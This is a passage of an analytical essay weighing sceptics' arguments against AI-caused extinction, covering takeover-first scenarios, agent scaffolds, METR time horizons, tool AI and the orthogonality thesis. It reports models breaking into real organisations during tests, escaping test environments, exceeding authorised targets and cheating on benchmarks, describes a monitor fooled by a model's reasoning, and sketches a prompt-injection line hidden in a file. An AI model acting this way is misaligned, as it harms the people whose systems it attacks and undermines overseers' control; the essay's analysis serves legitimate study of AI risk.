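People who wanted extinction could supply some of the four requirements, but they would have to want everyone dead, including themselves. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked people with nerve agent, hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. By Vermeer's estimate, that many survivors might have been enough to revive the species.

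### From calculation to physical power

RAND's second requirement has no counterpart among the five, but Milton Mueller has made an argument about it. Mueller thinks that people who fear AGI wrongly infer that a machine that calculates better than we do can do whatever it likes. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) summarises an earlier version of the argument, that it is unrealistic to assume advanced computing ability would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

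An argument can slide unnoticed from knowing how to do something to having the power to do it. Working out the best way to run a steelworks does not put anyone in charge of it. The owner has to agree, the workers have to turn up and the bank has to release the money, and any of them can refuse. Many brilliant people have no power. *Why They Disagree* sets out a related objection, that a runaway AI would have to commandeer more energy and material than the Earth can supply.

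The RAND team partly agrees with Mueller, since they also list control of physical systems as something an AI would need. But requiring "unlimited" control makes the sceptic's case too easy, because killing people takes far less. The climate scenario, for example, uses kinds of industry that already exist.

An AI would also not need a body. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it can act through people. It could hire someone, or mislead someone who already had access, and hardly any of these people would need to know what the whole project was for.

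An AI could also use machines that people have already built and connected. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that Vermeer helped organise and RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots may be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

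None of this is evidence that an AI could take control of such machines. The exercise assumed the takeover had already happened, because its purpose was to find out how a government would respond. But these examples do answer Mueller's argument in its general form. The gap between calculating and acting is real, but it was never very wide for anyone who could persuade other people to act, and it narrows every time somebody connects another pump, vehicle or factory to a network.

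Mueller's point is much stronger when applied to the last survivors. The existing machines an AI could take over are mostly where people have put them. An AI that controlled every city's water supply could kill a huge number of people, but that control would not let it harm a village with its own well. Human helpers would be unreliable, since most would stop once they saw what they were helping with. Control through existing people and machines might well be enough for a global catastrophe. To cause extinction, an AI would also need a way to reach places that have few machines and no willing helpers.

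### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, thinks that Vermeer's team at RAND asked the wrong question when it studied how many people each method could kill. A force that wants power over a country usually gets it by showing enough strength to make resistance look pointless, rather than by killing everyone there.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. About 1,150 people died, and a country of nine million surrendered. The dead were about 0.013% of the population, and the same share of 8.1 billion people would be about a million. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time. The risk therefore depends on how hard it is to win control, which is far easier than killing 99.99994% of humanity.

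This is a serious objection, and it changes which properties an AI would need and when. RAND's AI has to be ready for the collapse of society before it attacks, because nobody will be left to repair it. An AI that took control first could keep people working in the power stations and have them build whatever would eventually replace them, so it wouldn't need to be able to survive without people until the end. It would also have much less need for speed. Isolated communities are a problem for an attacker that must find them while the power is failing, but an AI that controlled the world's satellites, ships and police forces could take its time looking for them.

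The early requirements, however, become harder. An AI that rules openly has to withstand everyone who wants it gone, perhaps for decades, while one that strikes in secret has to stay hidden until the catastrophe is under way. Persuasion, defence and the ability to pursue a plan over a long time would matter more than in RAND's scenarios.

The Rotterdam figure is weak evidence. The bombing came four days after the German army had invaded, and the Dutch were surrendering to that army as well as to the bombers. The threat worked because Germany had soldiers to occupy the country afterwards and officials to run it. An AI would have to get soldiers and officials from somewhere, which raises Mueller's question again. The deaths in one air raid are also a poor measure of the losses in the whole conquest.

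The end of the German occupation of the Netherlands is an even bigger problem for the argument. The occupation ended after five years because the Allies defeated Germany. The Observatory's argument assumes that an AI that won control would keep it until it chose to use it. An AI that ruled the entire world would face no foreign armies, which is a reason to expect its control to last longer than the German occupation did. But the Observatory still has to explain why it would last long enough.

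The longer the AI has to rule, the more likely it is to lose control. If, for illustration, people have a 2% chance of regaining control each year, the chance that the AI is still in control after $n$ years is $0.98^n$, which is about 90% after 5 years, 36% after 50 and 2% after 200. A slower plan would give the AI more time to prepare, but it would also give people more chances to stop it. The yearly chance is unlikely to stay at 2%. It might fall as the AI replaced human soldiers and engineers with machines, or rise as people learned the AI's weaknesses. The Observatory's argument depends on it falling quickly, and the Rotterdam example gives no evidence about whether it would.

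Research on whether people could regain control has only begun, and the early findings are not very comforting. Many participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was behind the attack. They thought so because the AI had already spread so far, which the organisers had written into the scenario. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three extreme measures against an AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised tool AI to fight it. The first two would also damage or disrupt the electronics and communications that people rely on.

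Sienicki and Sienicki insist that people's failure to regain control by some date would not prove that they never could. They say a claim of permanence needs evidence about what would keep people from regaining control. If an AI could not run without human workers, people would have an obvious way to regain control, since the workers could stop working. So control that lasted long enough for a slow extinction would probably require something close to the independence from people that RAND included in its list.

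Lasting control would also remove one reason for an AI to kill people, since they could no longer interfere with it. The Observatory says that extinction could follow "if desired", but that phrase does not explain why an AI that already had control would desire it, or what else the AI might be doing that people could not survive.

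## Agency, and whether tools stay tools

RAND's scenarios all involve long, complicated work. In the sceptics' five-part argument, the AI would have to do this work alone for years. Some sceptics go further and say a computer can't direct itself at all, because it has no intentions. Researchers can measure how long AI systems work unattended, but whether the systems really intend anything is a philosophical question, and the danger may not depend on the answer.

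### The case that machines have no intentions

In a 2014 essay on Robohub, Rodney Brooks took examples from robots his own companies had made. He thought that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, perhaps had more volition and intention than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and circles a dirty patch until its sensor stops picking up the sound of grit. But it doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles, and it doesn't know that houses exist. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need both intent and an understanding of human goals, and that the machine learning of the time supplied neither. A program could learn to label a picture "cat" without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He thought that thirty years of work might, with spectacular luck, produce an AI with the intentionality of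 a lizard.

This argument depends on the state of engineering, so progress in engineering can make it obsolete. Language models can now explain how cats, dogs and salamanders are related, and they have learned a great deal about what people want. Brooks's timetable was poorly supported even then. He cited a study showing that forecasts of human-level AI were mostly guesses, then confidently forecast that it would take centuries. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that it was odd to do both.

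The philosopher John Searle raised an objection that engineering progress can't remove. He had argued since 1980 that running a program never amounts to understanding. A person who knows no Chinese could follow rules to give good answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes a review in which Searle applied this view to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Searle wrote that a machine without consciousness can't have real malicious motivation. In his view, computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and people merely design them to behave as if they had a psychology. He concluded that there is no real danger of their rising up and killing us "all by themselves".

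In the same passage, however, Searle finds it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every human they recognise. If a robot can kill people without beliefs or desires, its lack of them doesn't keep us safe. Searle's argument then depends on the claim that machines would never do this unless a conscious being had set them to. But programs often do things their programmers never intended, and they don't have to be conscious to do so.

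Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, made a more specific argument on the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. In outline, Saba's *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* runs as follows:

1. To cause harm by its own decision, a system needs a plan made of subgoals.
2. Before it moves to the second subgoal, it has to know that it has achieved the first.
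3. To know this, it has to know what is true now that was not true before.
4. A language model cannot decide what is true.
5. Therefore a language model cannot carry out a harmful plan.

This argument has the advantage of being testable, since it predicts that language models will get stuck partway through a plan. Its weak point is the inference that a system must know what is true to achieve a subgoal. A system can move on at the right moment if it has a signal that usually changes when the subgoal is complete. Brooks's Roomba, for example, leaves a dirty patch when the noise drops below a threshold, and doesn't need to know what dirt is. A language model gets the same kind of signal when it runs code and the code either works or returns an error.

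Signals can mislead. A Roomba with a faulty sensor, for example, would leave grit on the carpet. So Saba has given a reason to expect language models to misjudge what they have achieved, but a system that makes such mistakes can still do damage.

### Prediction and effective action

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that Brooks and Searle were attacking a film plot in which AI grows more human until it resents its makers. Bostrom was concerned about a system that gets better at predicting the world and at finding sequences of actions that bring about a given result. Neither ability requires feelings, and both are so useful that companies will pay to develop them. MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that the primary concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision here is one that scores well on whatever goal the designers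 specified.

Russell gave a mathematical reason why such decisions could be disastrous. If a goal depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose that a controller divides 10 units of water between a factory, which gets $x$, and a village, which gets $y$, so that $x + y = 10$. If its goal is to maximise the factory's output, $\sqrt{x}$, the best choice is

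$$x = 10, \quad y = 0.$$

If the goal is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the best choice is $x = y = 5$. The villagers do not appear in the first controller's formula, and its choice involves no hostility toward them.

A water controller could not take over anything. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a widely used account of what a dangerous system would need. A system is an agentic planner if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

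A chess program plans very well, but its model of the world covers only the chessboard, so it has no strategic awareness. A route planner models real streets but doesn't drive the car. A chatbot that can explain why some coups succeed has much of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, but it isn't using that knowledge to plan anything.

Searle could accept all of these definitions by adding "as if" to each, but a system with as-if plans would still take the same actions. A better objection would be that consciousness affects what a system can do. Someone who believes this has to say which actions an unconscious machine could not take, and the number of plausible candidates has been falling.

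### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. On its own, it writes something and stops, so it is as passive as Saba describes. To turn it into an agent, developers run it inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools and passes text back and forth. Suppose a shop's website shows the wrong price for a kettle and the owner asks an agent to fix it.

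1. **The scaffold puts the goal in the prompt.** The owner's request goes into the text that the model will read, together with a list of tools and instructions for using them. The goal comes from the owner, within limits that the developer has set.
2. **The model proposes an action.** It continues the text with a request to open the file of prices. The owner never mentioned this file. The subgoal comes from the model, which has learned in training how such repairs usually go.
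3. **The scaffold makes the tool call.** It opens the file. No new goal comes in here, because the scaffold runs any request it recognises unless a rule forbids it.
4. **The scaffold feeds the result back.** It adds the contents of the file to the text. The price in the file is correct, so the fault must be elsewhere. A stranger's goal can slip in at this point. If somebody has hidden a line in the file telling AI agents to send them the customer list, the model may treat it as an instruction.
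5. **The loop repeats.** The model reads the longer text and proposes another action, until it writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. The owner's goal still guides the work because the request is still in the text.

In symbols, let $h_t$ be the text after $t$ rounds. The model picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the computer returns a result $o_t$, and the scaffold joins the pieces together:

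$$h_{t+1} = h_t + a_t + o_t.$$

The model usually stays the same throughout, while the text changes. The text serves as the agent's memory and records its progress and purpose.

Training can also teach a model to keep trying, even when nothing in the prompt tells it to. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it so that actions that led to success become more likely. An agent can therefore have a final goal that a person chose, subgoals that no person chose, and persistence that comes from its training. A good part of the "intent" that Brooks says is missing is in a sentence that a user wrote.

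### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times human experts on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a task takes an expert, the curve has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

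where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the agent has a 50% chance, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon.

The time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, based on how many hours the task takes a person. Despite its name, it does not measure how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

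GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to get from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year.

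The estimates become less reliable as the tasks get longer. Before the update, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR also could not give a firm time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

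The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling of the time horizon need not mean steady progress.

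Agents look much weaker in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. (These figures are for 80% success, so they aren't directly comparable with the working week, which is a 50% figure.) In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

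METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score them. Projects that last months are seldom like that, because their aims start out vague, their results arrive late, and other people react to them. The November update included some work that depends on judgement, and the models did badly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

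A rough calculation shows why judgement matters so much over long periods. Suppose that a year's project consists of 50 week-long steps and that an agent has a 50% chance at each. The chance of getting through all of them is $0.5^{50}$, or less than one in a quadrillion. Now suppose that the agent can tell when a step has failed and can try up to ten times. The chance becomes

$$\left(1 - 0.5^{10}\right)^{50} \approx 0.95.$$

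Whether an agent can complete a project depends almost entirely on whether it can recognise its failures and whether trying again helps. The first condition is the part of Saba's argument most worth keeping. On the second, METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A single step that the agent always fails would stop the project, unless the agent found a way around it or got a person to do it.

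An AI agent could pursue a goal for years over many separate runs, so the sceptics' requirement that it do so is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A Roomba can clean a house for years by starting again every day with the same instruction, and an agent can also leave notes for its next run. But agents are not yet competent at slow, unclear work that people are trying to stop. The routes to extinction that RAND studied would involve a great deal of such work, though people could direct some of it.

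### Break-ins without a goal of the machine's own

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and had an open connection. The four incidents comprised seven runs, and each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by a single copy of a model, without human intervention.

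Unlike METR's time horizon, this directly measures how long an agent kept going by itself. It falls far short of the sceptics' requirement, since 34 hours is about 0.4% of a year.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. It pursued several subgoals that nobody had given it. It needed an email address for the exercise, and registering one required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for the number. When it couldn't get one, it found an email provider that didn't require it. Mythos 5 recognized the failure and changed its plan, whereas Saba's argument implies that a language model would get stuck at the first subgoal that failed. It also did real damage while repeatedly writing, despite strong evidence to the contrary, that the internet around it was a simulation.

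The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran that case from points partway through, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, which is nearly the opposite of acting on a will of its own.

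Anthropic found no sign that the agents pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with each other, or tried to evade oversight. Searle could therefore say that people supplied every final goal in these incidents, and that seems right. The break-ins were still possible because the models had an assigned goal, could invent subgoals, and had too little restraint about what they would do to reach them. An AI that chose its own final goals would be a different and perhaps worse problem, but an AI can evidently have dangerous agency without doing so.

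The incidents are weaker evidence about whether a harmless task could lead to an attack. These models were told to hack something and hacked the wrong target. They also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But when it tested models on simulated jobs outside cybersecurity, such as general software engineering, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none. *GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI product announcement, reports a similar improvement. In a test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

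Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat on its tasks. That version attacked a simulated copy of the company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models in the same comparison did. This kind of recklessness therefore depends heavily on training.

Readers should treat a company's account of its own models with some care, and Anthropic has already had to correct itself once. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. METR is investigating independently.

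### The debate over tool AI

If much of an agent's agency comes from a loop around the model, people could choose not to build the loop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it. He thought even very advanced AI could work this way, so people would see a plan before deciding whether to act on it.

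The leading products of 2026 do not work like this. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as a model that fills in forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software by itself. Showing a plan to a person is now optional. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden) checks proposed actions so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic calculated that this classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident described above, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

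The essayist Gwern Branwen had predicted this development in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern argued that having a person approve every recommendation is slow and expensive, so a business that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. Gwern also argued that a system that can choose which data to look at, or which experiment to run, will learn more than one that passively receives data.

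Gwern has been largely right about both commercial pressure and learning. The commercial pressure is clear from the products, and Newsroom America attributes recent gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which models improve through their own attempts.

Even so, people are still involved in the process. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is roughly what one would expect from Gwern's economic argument if models were still poor at judgement, because human judgement would then be worth the delay. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

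In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised a different problem, which would remain even if a person approved every plan. A powerful tool searches through possible answers and may find one that nobody intended. Bostrom described a case in which researchers had a program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that seemed essential. The resulting circuit worked as a makeshift radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. An engineer who approved the design from a diagram might well have missed this. Someone could also deliberately act on a dangerous answer, even if the machine had no agency.

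GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is a modern example of a search that met a goal as stated but not as intended. Bostrom also suspected that a sufficiently sophisticated search would start to manage its own work intelligently and so come to look like an agent. Developers deliberately turned their models into agents, so it is hard to say whether a pure tool would have come to look like one on its own.

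In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, described comprehensive AI services, an alternative to building one giant tool or one giant agent. Many separate systems would each do a bounded job with limited resources, and together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including develop better AI. People could still build agents with long-term goals, but they could get the benefits from services that have no such goals, such as a translation service.

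As in Drexler's approach, companies sell AI by the task, and most runs begin with an assignment and end when it is complete. But Drexler emphasised specialised services, whereas the same general model now translates, programs and breaks into computers. The runs in Anthropic's incidents were also meant to be bounded. Each had a single task and a single copy of a model, but the boundary failed because of one configuration error. Drexler's approach protects better against a system that pursues its own goals than against one that takes reckless actions during an assigned task.

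The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They would build a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that tries to explain the world and has no goals to pursue in it. One part of the system generates theories that could account for the data. Another answers questions by weighing what each theory implies:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{theory}) \, P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}).$$

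The Scientist AI outputs probabilities, which scientists could use to choose experiments. A company could also use them as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Before the agent ran a command, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the command was to cause serious harm, and the software running the agent would block the command if the estimate was too high.

Anthropic's incidents suggest that such a guardrail would be useful but difficult to get right. One of the company's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only what had happened, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A Scientist AI is supposed to treat a statement as something somebody wrote, and to infer what would explain their writing it. This is the right remedy in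 principle, but the 2025 paper is a research plan, and it is not yet known whether anyone can make such a system good enough to judge the strongest agents.

As a replacement for agents, the Scientist AI has the same weakness as Karnofsky's tool. Someone could ask it which action $a$ is most likely to achieve a goal, given everything that has happened so far, and have a scaffold carry out

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} P(\text{goal achieved} \mid a, h_t),$$

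add the result to $h_t$, and ask again. That is the agent loop, with a better predictor inside it. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop safer AI of this kind, which spares its researchers the commercial pressure that Gwern described. It would not spare anyone else who got hold of the finished model.

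## Emotions and the motive to harm

The Claude models that broke into real organisations pursued only the goals people had assigned them, as far as Anthropic could tell. Many sceptics think the argument that AI threatens human extinction fails because a machine without feelings would have no motive of its own to kill anyone.

### Where the drive to dominate comes from

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in Scientific American in September 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Animals, unlike AI systems, got their goals from natural selection, which built the urge to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Our ancestors were also social and often violent primates, whose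 intelligence helped them gain rank and have more offspring, so we are used to seeing intelligence and ambition together.

Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone does.

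This is a good argument against the idea that a machine will start to want power once it is clever enough. But it doesn't show that a machine without that desire is harmless. Elephants, for example, can eat a farmer's entire crop in a night without wanting to dominate the farmer.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accused AI pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He found it telling that they never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. He added in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018) that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

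Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who taught at Stanford, also thought that machines have no feelings and will not take over. But in Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he remarked that machines don't have to be ethical, only to behave in ways that society finds acceptable. That seems right, and by the same reasoning a self-driving car could harm people without malice. Kaplan himself says that a car that kept running people over would be a bad design.

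### Whether choosing requires emotion

A sceptic could go further and argue that a system without emotions couldn't pursue any goal effectively, because choosing depends on emotion. The best evidence for this comes from people with brain damage. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their IQ, memory, language and logic were normal, but they planned their days badly, chose unsuitable friends and business partners, and lost money and social standing. They also showed and felt much less emotion than before.

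The research began with a patient known as Elliot. Linquist and Bartol recount in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers* that surgeons removed this part of Elliot's brain when he was 35. He had been a successful accountant with a family. After the operation, he lost his job because he was late and disorganised, he lost his savings in an ill-conceived partnership, and his marriage ended. Yet he still scored normally or better on tests of intelligence and social understanding. *Discover* retells Damasio's story of a patient who spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible appointment dates.

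Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When a situation turns out well or badly, the brain links it to the bodily state that came with the outcome. When a similar situation arises, the brain reactivates that state, or a simulation of it, which marks some options as good or bad before any careful reasoning and leaves fewer to compare. For example, someone who plans five steps ahead with ten options at each step has $10^5$, or 100,000, sequences to compare. If markers rule out eight of the ten options at each step, only $2^5$, or 32, remain.

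The main laboratory evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and try to find the most profitable one. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, patients' skin responded to wins and losses, but they did not develop the anticipatory response that distinguishes bad decks from good ones.

It is unclear how much this shows. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes the objection that healthy players can work out early which decks are good, and that the original questions were too vague to reveal that they knew. If so, players may not need an emotional hunch. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that the emotion may come after the choice rather than before it, although defenders reply that none of these criticisms refutes the hypothesis and that other kinds of data support it.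 *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the hypothesis as a revival of a nineteenth-century theory that the evidence overwhelmingly contradicts.

Linquist and Bartol argue that there is no single hypothesis to test. They count at least 38 versions, which differ over whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and which stage of a decision they affect. In their view, the evidence suggests that markers do not help people generate or compare options. If markers do anything, they may help people notice that they need to make a decision, or act on one they have already made.

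Even if Damasio's hypothesis is right, it doesn't rule out a dangerous machine without emotions. Damasio says that patients without markers can still decide by comparing options logically, though this is slow and error-prone. He also thinks markers can work unconsciously, so the hypothesis requires a signal that ranks options, not a feeling. The score a chess program gives each position is such a signal. If Linquist and Bartol are right that markers may supply the push to act, a language model can get that push from its scaffold, which carries out the actions the model proposes.

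### Goals that leave people out

Zador, LeCun and Pinker all think that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. Nick Bostrom agrees in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where his orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The sceptics conclude that we have no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want to dominate us, while Bostrom draws the compatible conclusion that we have no reason to expect it to care about us either.

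Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In this sense, a being could be intelligent without recognising that some goals are foolish or wicked. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example by arranging all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI system could plan very well and lack whatever it takes to be moved by moral truths, if there are any.

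The orthogonality thesis has small exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is possible. It refutes the idea that a superintelligence would have to be wise and kind, but it doesn't show how likely a harmful goal is. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which should make some goals far more likely than others. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal we liked.

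In Bostrom's most famous illustration, a machine makes paperclips. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines that well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine has no hostility toward people, but its goal gives no weight to their need for the planet.

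If such a machine is possible, the example shows that extinction doesn't require hostility, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. The example assumes a system with a single, clearly defined top goal. Bostrom points out that people often have no identifiable top goal, and the language models of 2026 don't obviously have one either. The example also assumes that the machine has enough power to overcome all resistance, which is a large assumption about capability rather than motive.

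In Popular Science, Pinker called such scenarios self-refuting because they require people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. Pinker argued that understanding a speaker's intent is part of intelligence, so a superintelligence wouldn't make such an elementary mistake.

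Pinker is right that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, and language models already interpret most everyday requests sensibly. But his second point fails because of his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A machine could know what people want without wanting it too, just as a burglar knows that the owner wants to keep the television. For example, a paperclip machine could understand exactly where its programmers had gone wrong and still keep making paperclips.

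Pinker's first point is more serious, because developers do test their systems. He expected them to have plenty of time for this, and in 2015 he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", but progress is no longer slow. Anthropic's incidents also happened during testing, when nobody had handed over control of anything.

### The argument over safeguards

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online argument between several leading researchers, prompted by the *Scientific American* article. In it, Stuart Russell described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, its best strategy is to disable them, even though the model includes no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

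Zador replied that killing people is a peculiar way to solve a problem. If you ask for two numbers that add up to 4, 642 and −638 are a correct answer, but hardly a natural one. He thought killing everyone would be the best strategy only in extremely rare scenarios.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI would choose extermination as a means. It works less well when the deaths are a side effect, because then the AI doesn't have to choose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human survival depends on twenty features of the environment, such as the temperature and the oxygen in the air. Suppose also that some enormous project has a 90% chance of leaving each of them within the range people can tolerate. If the features are independent, the chance that all twenty stay within that range is

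$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

The other 88% of outcomes are fatal, although the plan includes nothing about people. But this reasoning applies only to projects that change the whole planet. A smaller project would leave survivors elsewhere, and very few systems could carry out a planet-wide one.

LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the objective. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. If a safeguard failed, he said, designers could change the objective, which is much easier to do with a machine than with a person. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years before.

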